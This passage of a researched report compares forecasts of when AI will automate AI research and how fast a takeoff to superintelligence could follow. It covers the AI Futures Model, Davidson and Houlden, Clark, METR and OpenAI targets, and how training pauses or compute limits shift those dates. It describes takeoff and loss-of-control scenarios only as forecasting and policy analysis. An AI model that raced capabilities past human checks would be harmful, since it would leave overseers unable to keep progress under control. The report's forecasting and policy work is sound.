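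For each doubling of research speed to take less time than the last, research taste must improve faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling requires twice as much research as the one before. If better taste makes experiments 2.9 times as productive in the meantime, the next doubling takes about 0.7 times as long. If it makes them only 1.67 times as productive, the next doubling takes 1.2 times as long.

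With Lifland's median settings, the ratio is 1.2, so taste alone would not keep research accelerating. Ten doublings would make research about a thousand times as fast. If the first doubling took four months, all ten would take 13 months at a ratio of 0.7, but more than eight and a half years at 1.2. The estimate is very uncertain. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 forecast.

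Takeoffs in the model are faster than these ratios suggest because the model also includes new chips and further gains in coding. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates are 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy.

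The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Project's model makes very fast takeoffs less likely, because it now accounts for a company having to train an AI system before it can benefit from better software. In the direction of faster takeoff, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste after seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research. His co-author Brendan Halstead says Opus 5 is on par with human experts in that evaluation. However, its tasks have checkable answers, and the shadow evaluations found the greatest weaknesses in work without checkable answers.

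Davidson and Houlden start later, when AI already does all AI research, and assume that the company gets no more chips. Progress first jumps to between 2 and 32 times its earlier speed. It then accelerates or slows down depending on r, until software approaches its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Today's pace of progress comes partly from new chips. If software accounts for half of it, compressing three years into one means improving software six times as fast as now.

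| | AI 2027 forecast | AI Futures Model | Davidson and Houlden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting milestone | Superhuman coder | Automated coder | Full automation of AI research |
| Speed-up | Tenfold progress by mid-2027 in the scenario | Coding about 32 times as fast at the start, in the median case | Software progress 2 to 32 times as fast at the start |
| Supply of chips | Fixed | Growing | Fixed |
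| What can stop it | Diminishing returns | Ideas getting harder to find, too few chips for experiments, limits of intelligence | Diminishing returns, limits of software |
| Result | Superintelligence within months | Superintelligence within a year (26%) or three years (43%) | More than three years' progress in under one year (60%) |

The percentages in the last row measure different things. Three years of progress at today's pace might turn a system that matches good researchers into one that beats the best of them, but might still leave it well short of superintelligence. The older AI 2027 calculation also assumed a fixed supply of chips, so a takeoff without accelerating returns had little to keep it going, and the outcomes were mostly very fast or very slow. In the newer model, computing power grows, which makes intermediate speeds more likely.

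Davidson and Houlden also disagree with AI Futures Project about what to measure. They convert every improvement into a larger number of parallel workers, which AI Futures Project considers a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste. Taste may well matter most, but researchers have far more data on efficiency. The newer model's estimate of how quickly taste improves comes from how fast AI has moved through the human range on other skills.

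None of these calculations provides much support for premise 5. The AI Futures Model mainly tracks how well AI does AI research, and its authors call the conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. If progress stayed narrow, the model could correctly date a superhuman AI researcher and still be wrong by many years about superintelligence. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speeds than on dates. He expected little evidence on takeoff during 2026 and thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than better estimates of the inputs.

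### Dates for different milestones

The main forecasts of when AI will automate its own research fall between 2028 and about 2032, but few refer to the same event. Besides his forecast for the end of 2028, Clark gives a 30% chance that a system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2027. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts when AI will automate almost all research tasks. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics estimated dates for much more demanding milestones.

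| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | A frontier model can train its successor with no human involved | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher advances deep learning and alignment research under human supervision | Company target of March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI can complete AI research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 by extrapolation |
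| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Median of mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | The same | Median of mid-2030 |
| METR's simpler model | AI automates 99% of AI research | About 2032 |
| AI academics, 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every possible task | Median of 2047 |
| AI academics, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | Median of 2116 |

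The last two rows show how much wording can matter. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the median dates are 69 years apart. Answers also changed greatly depending on whether respondents had to give the probability of a milestone by a fixed year or the year by which it would reach a fixed probability. AI Futures Project takes this second effect as a sign that most experts have not thought much about such forecasts. The survey also predates nearly all the agents discussed so far, so it is weak evidence about the next few years.

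OpenAI's date and Clark's are compatible. An AI researcher that works under supervision is easier to build than a model that builds its successor alone, so OpenAI could meet its target on time while Clark's system is still years away. OpenAI's date is also a goal, and the company has not given a probability of meeting it.

Clark and Lifland, however, disagree about how quickly AI will progress. A model has to be able to do the coding before it can build its successor, so Clark's milestone should normally come after Lifland's. Yet Clark thinks the harder milestone will probably arrive by the end of 2028, while Lifland gives the easier one only an even chance by mid-2030. The definitions may explain a little of this gap, because a company might keep its engineers if an AI system could do their work only at great expense, but they can't easily explain all of it.

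Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much progress engineering alone can produce. Clark thinks AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, and that most progress needs little more. He gives 2027 a lower probability because he thinks research also requires some creativity, which AI has not yet shown in a transformative way. He has said more clearly than most other forecasters what would change his mind. If the system he predicts has not appeared by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent something new.

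The dates that Chan and colleagues extrapolate depend on the required success rate. They extend METR's time horizons, which they say have doubled about every three months since 2024. If that pace continues from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, AI would complete half of all three-month projects (about 480 working hours) by mid-2027. Requiring an 80% success rate cuts the horizon to about a fifth and moves the date to early 2028. If horizons instead doubled every seven months, as they did at first, the two dates would be early 2029 and mid-2030. All four dates assume that real research projects are no harder for AI than METR's tidier tasks.

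The AI Futures Model used to depend just as heavily on how time horizons grow. According to METR's note, changing just the setting that controls whether each doubling is easier than the last could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own alternative has eight settings instead of 33, so it is easier to check but leaves out more of what might speed research up or slow it down.

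In August 2026 the AI Futures Project staff added a method that relies less on time horizons. They estimate how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies, then extend the trend in the extra speed (the speed-up minus one). Kokotajlo's central estimates are that the speed-up is twofold today, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that the speed-up will be twentyfold when the automated coder arrives. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the automated coder arrives in spring 2028.

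The date depends heavily on the starting value. If AI now speeds up coding by only 20%, the extra speed has to grow from 0.2 to 19, and the date moves to spring 2029. Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold speed-up in October. If that figure were right for coding, the same formula would put the automated coder only about four months away. METR gave those reports very little weight, and the implausibly short estimate supports its caution.

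The doubling time is no better established. AI Futures Project bases it partly on two surveys at Anthropic, which suggest the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the earlier figure is a median among especially heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean, so they are not strictly comparable.

AI Futures Project's three methods, which use time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue, give similar dates for the automated coder, and the August update moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. They also find that progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Halstead is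 less confident than the model, giving a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

Another group of forecasters considered a change in pace instead of a level of automation. In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median AI expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predictions, gave 8%.

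Those numbers now look low. In an October 2026 assessment, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and possibly as much as three times as fast. AI Futures Project treats the Epoch Capabilities Index as linear in the logarithm of effective compute, so if the index rose twice as fast, effective compute would be growing twice as fast. Anthropic is only one company, and its pace could fall again, but 2029 is still more than two years away.

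### What a pause does to a forecast

Dates also depend on whether companies choose to go as fast as they can. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, this time with no fixed end date. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

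Short pauses barely change long forecasts. Stopping all work for two weeks would delay a milestone by two weeks, which is small compared with the two years between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts. The company would lose less than two weeks if researchers continued with other experiments and used the results in the delayed run. A pause at one company also doesn't change the earliest date for a milestone if a competitor gets there first.

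If a company repeatedly paused work, for a quarter of the time in total, a milestone that was 24 months away would take 32 months to reach. During a takeoff in which progress was ten times as fast as today, a two-week pause would delay as much progress as now takes 20 weeks. It would also give safety researchers two more weeks to examine a system before a much better one replaced it.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could instead limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period. If the rules allowed 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the present rate in AI Futures Project's model, progress would stay at that rate even if AI did all the research. However, someone would have to measure capabilities reliably, including those of unreleased models.

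Many forecasts leave out all such measures. AI Futures Project's documentation used to imply that its forecasts allowed for political and other non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters had assumed they didn't. Since August 2026, its dates have been conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. The staff consider this more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown is. It also makes the forecasts useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, since they show what would happen if it didn't.

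The condition makes forecasts harder to compare. Clark gives the probability that his system will exist by the end of 2028, so his 60% should already allow for pauses and regulation. If Lifland allowed for them too, his median would move later and the gap between the two forecasts would widen. The condition also makes the forecasts harder to judge afterwards. If the automated coder is late after a year of pauses, people will disagree about whether the forecasters were wrong or the pauses caused the delay.

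Some people now want much longer delays. Clark reports that about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *AI 2040* presents a scenario in which governments do what AI Futures Project thinks they should, and action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That ten-year delay is larger than the gap between any two of the forecasts above for automating AI research, so policy could affect the date more than most of the technical disagreements do.

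A delay could also make the eventual takeoff faster. Kokotajlo suspects that if automated research arrives later, companies will have accumulated so many chips that progress will then be extremely fast. A pause in training could have this effect if companies could keep buying chips, leaving society with more time before the takeoff but less during it. To avoid this, governments would also have to limit the computing power available for AI development. AI Futures Project now simulates training runs partly to estimate the effect of such limits.
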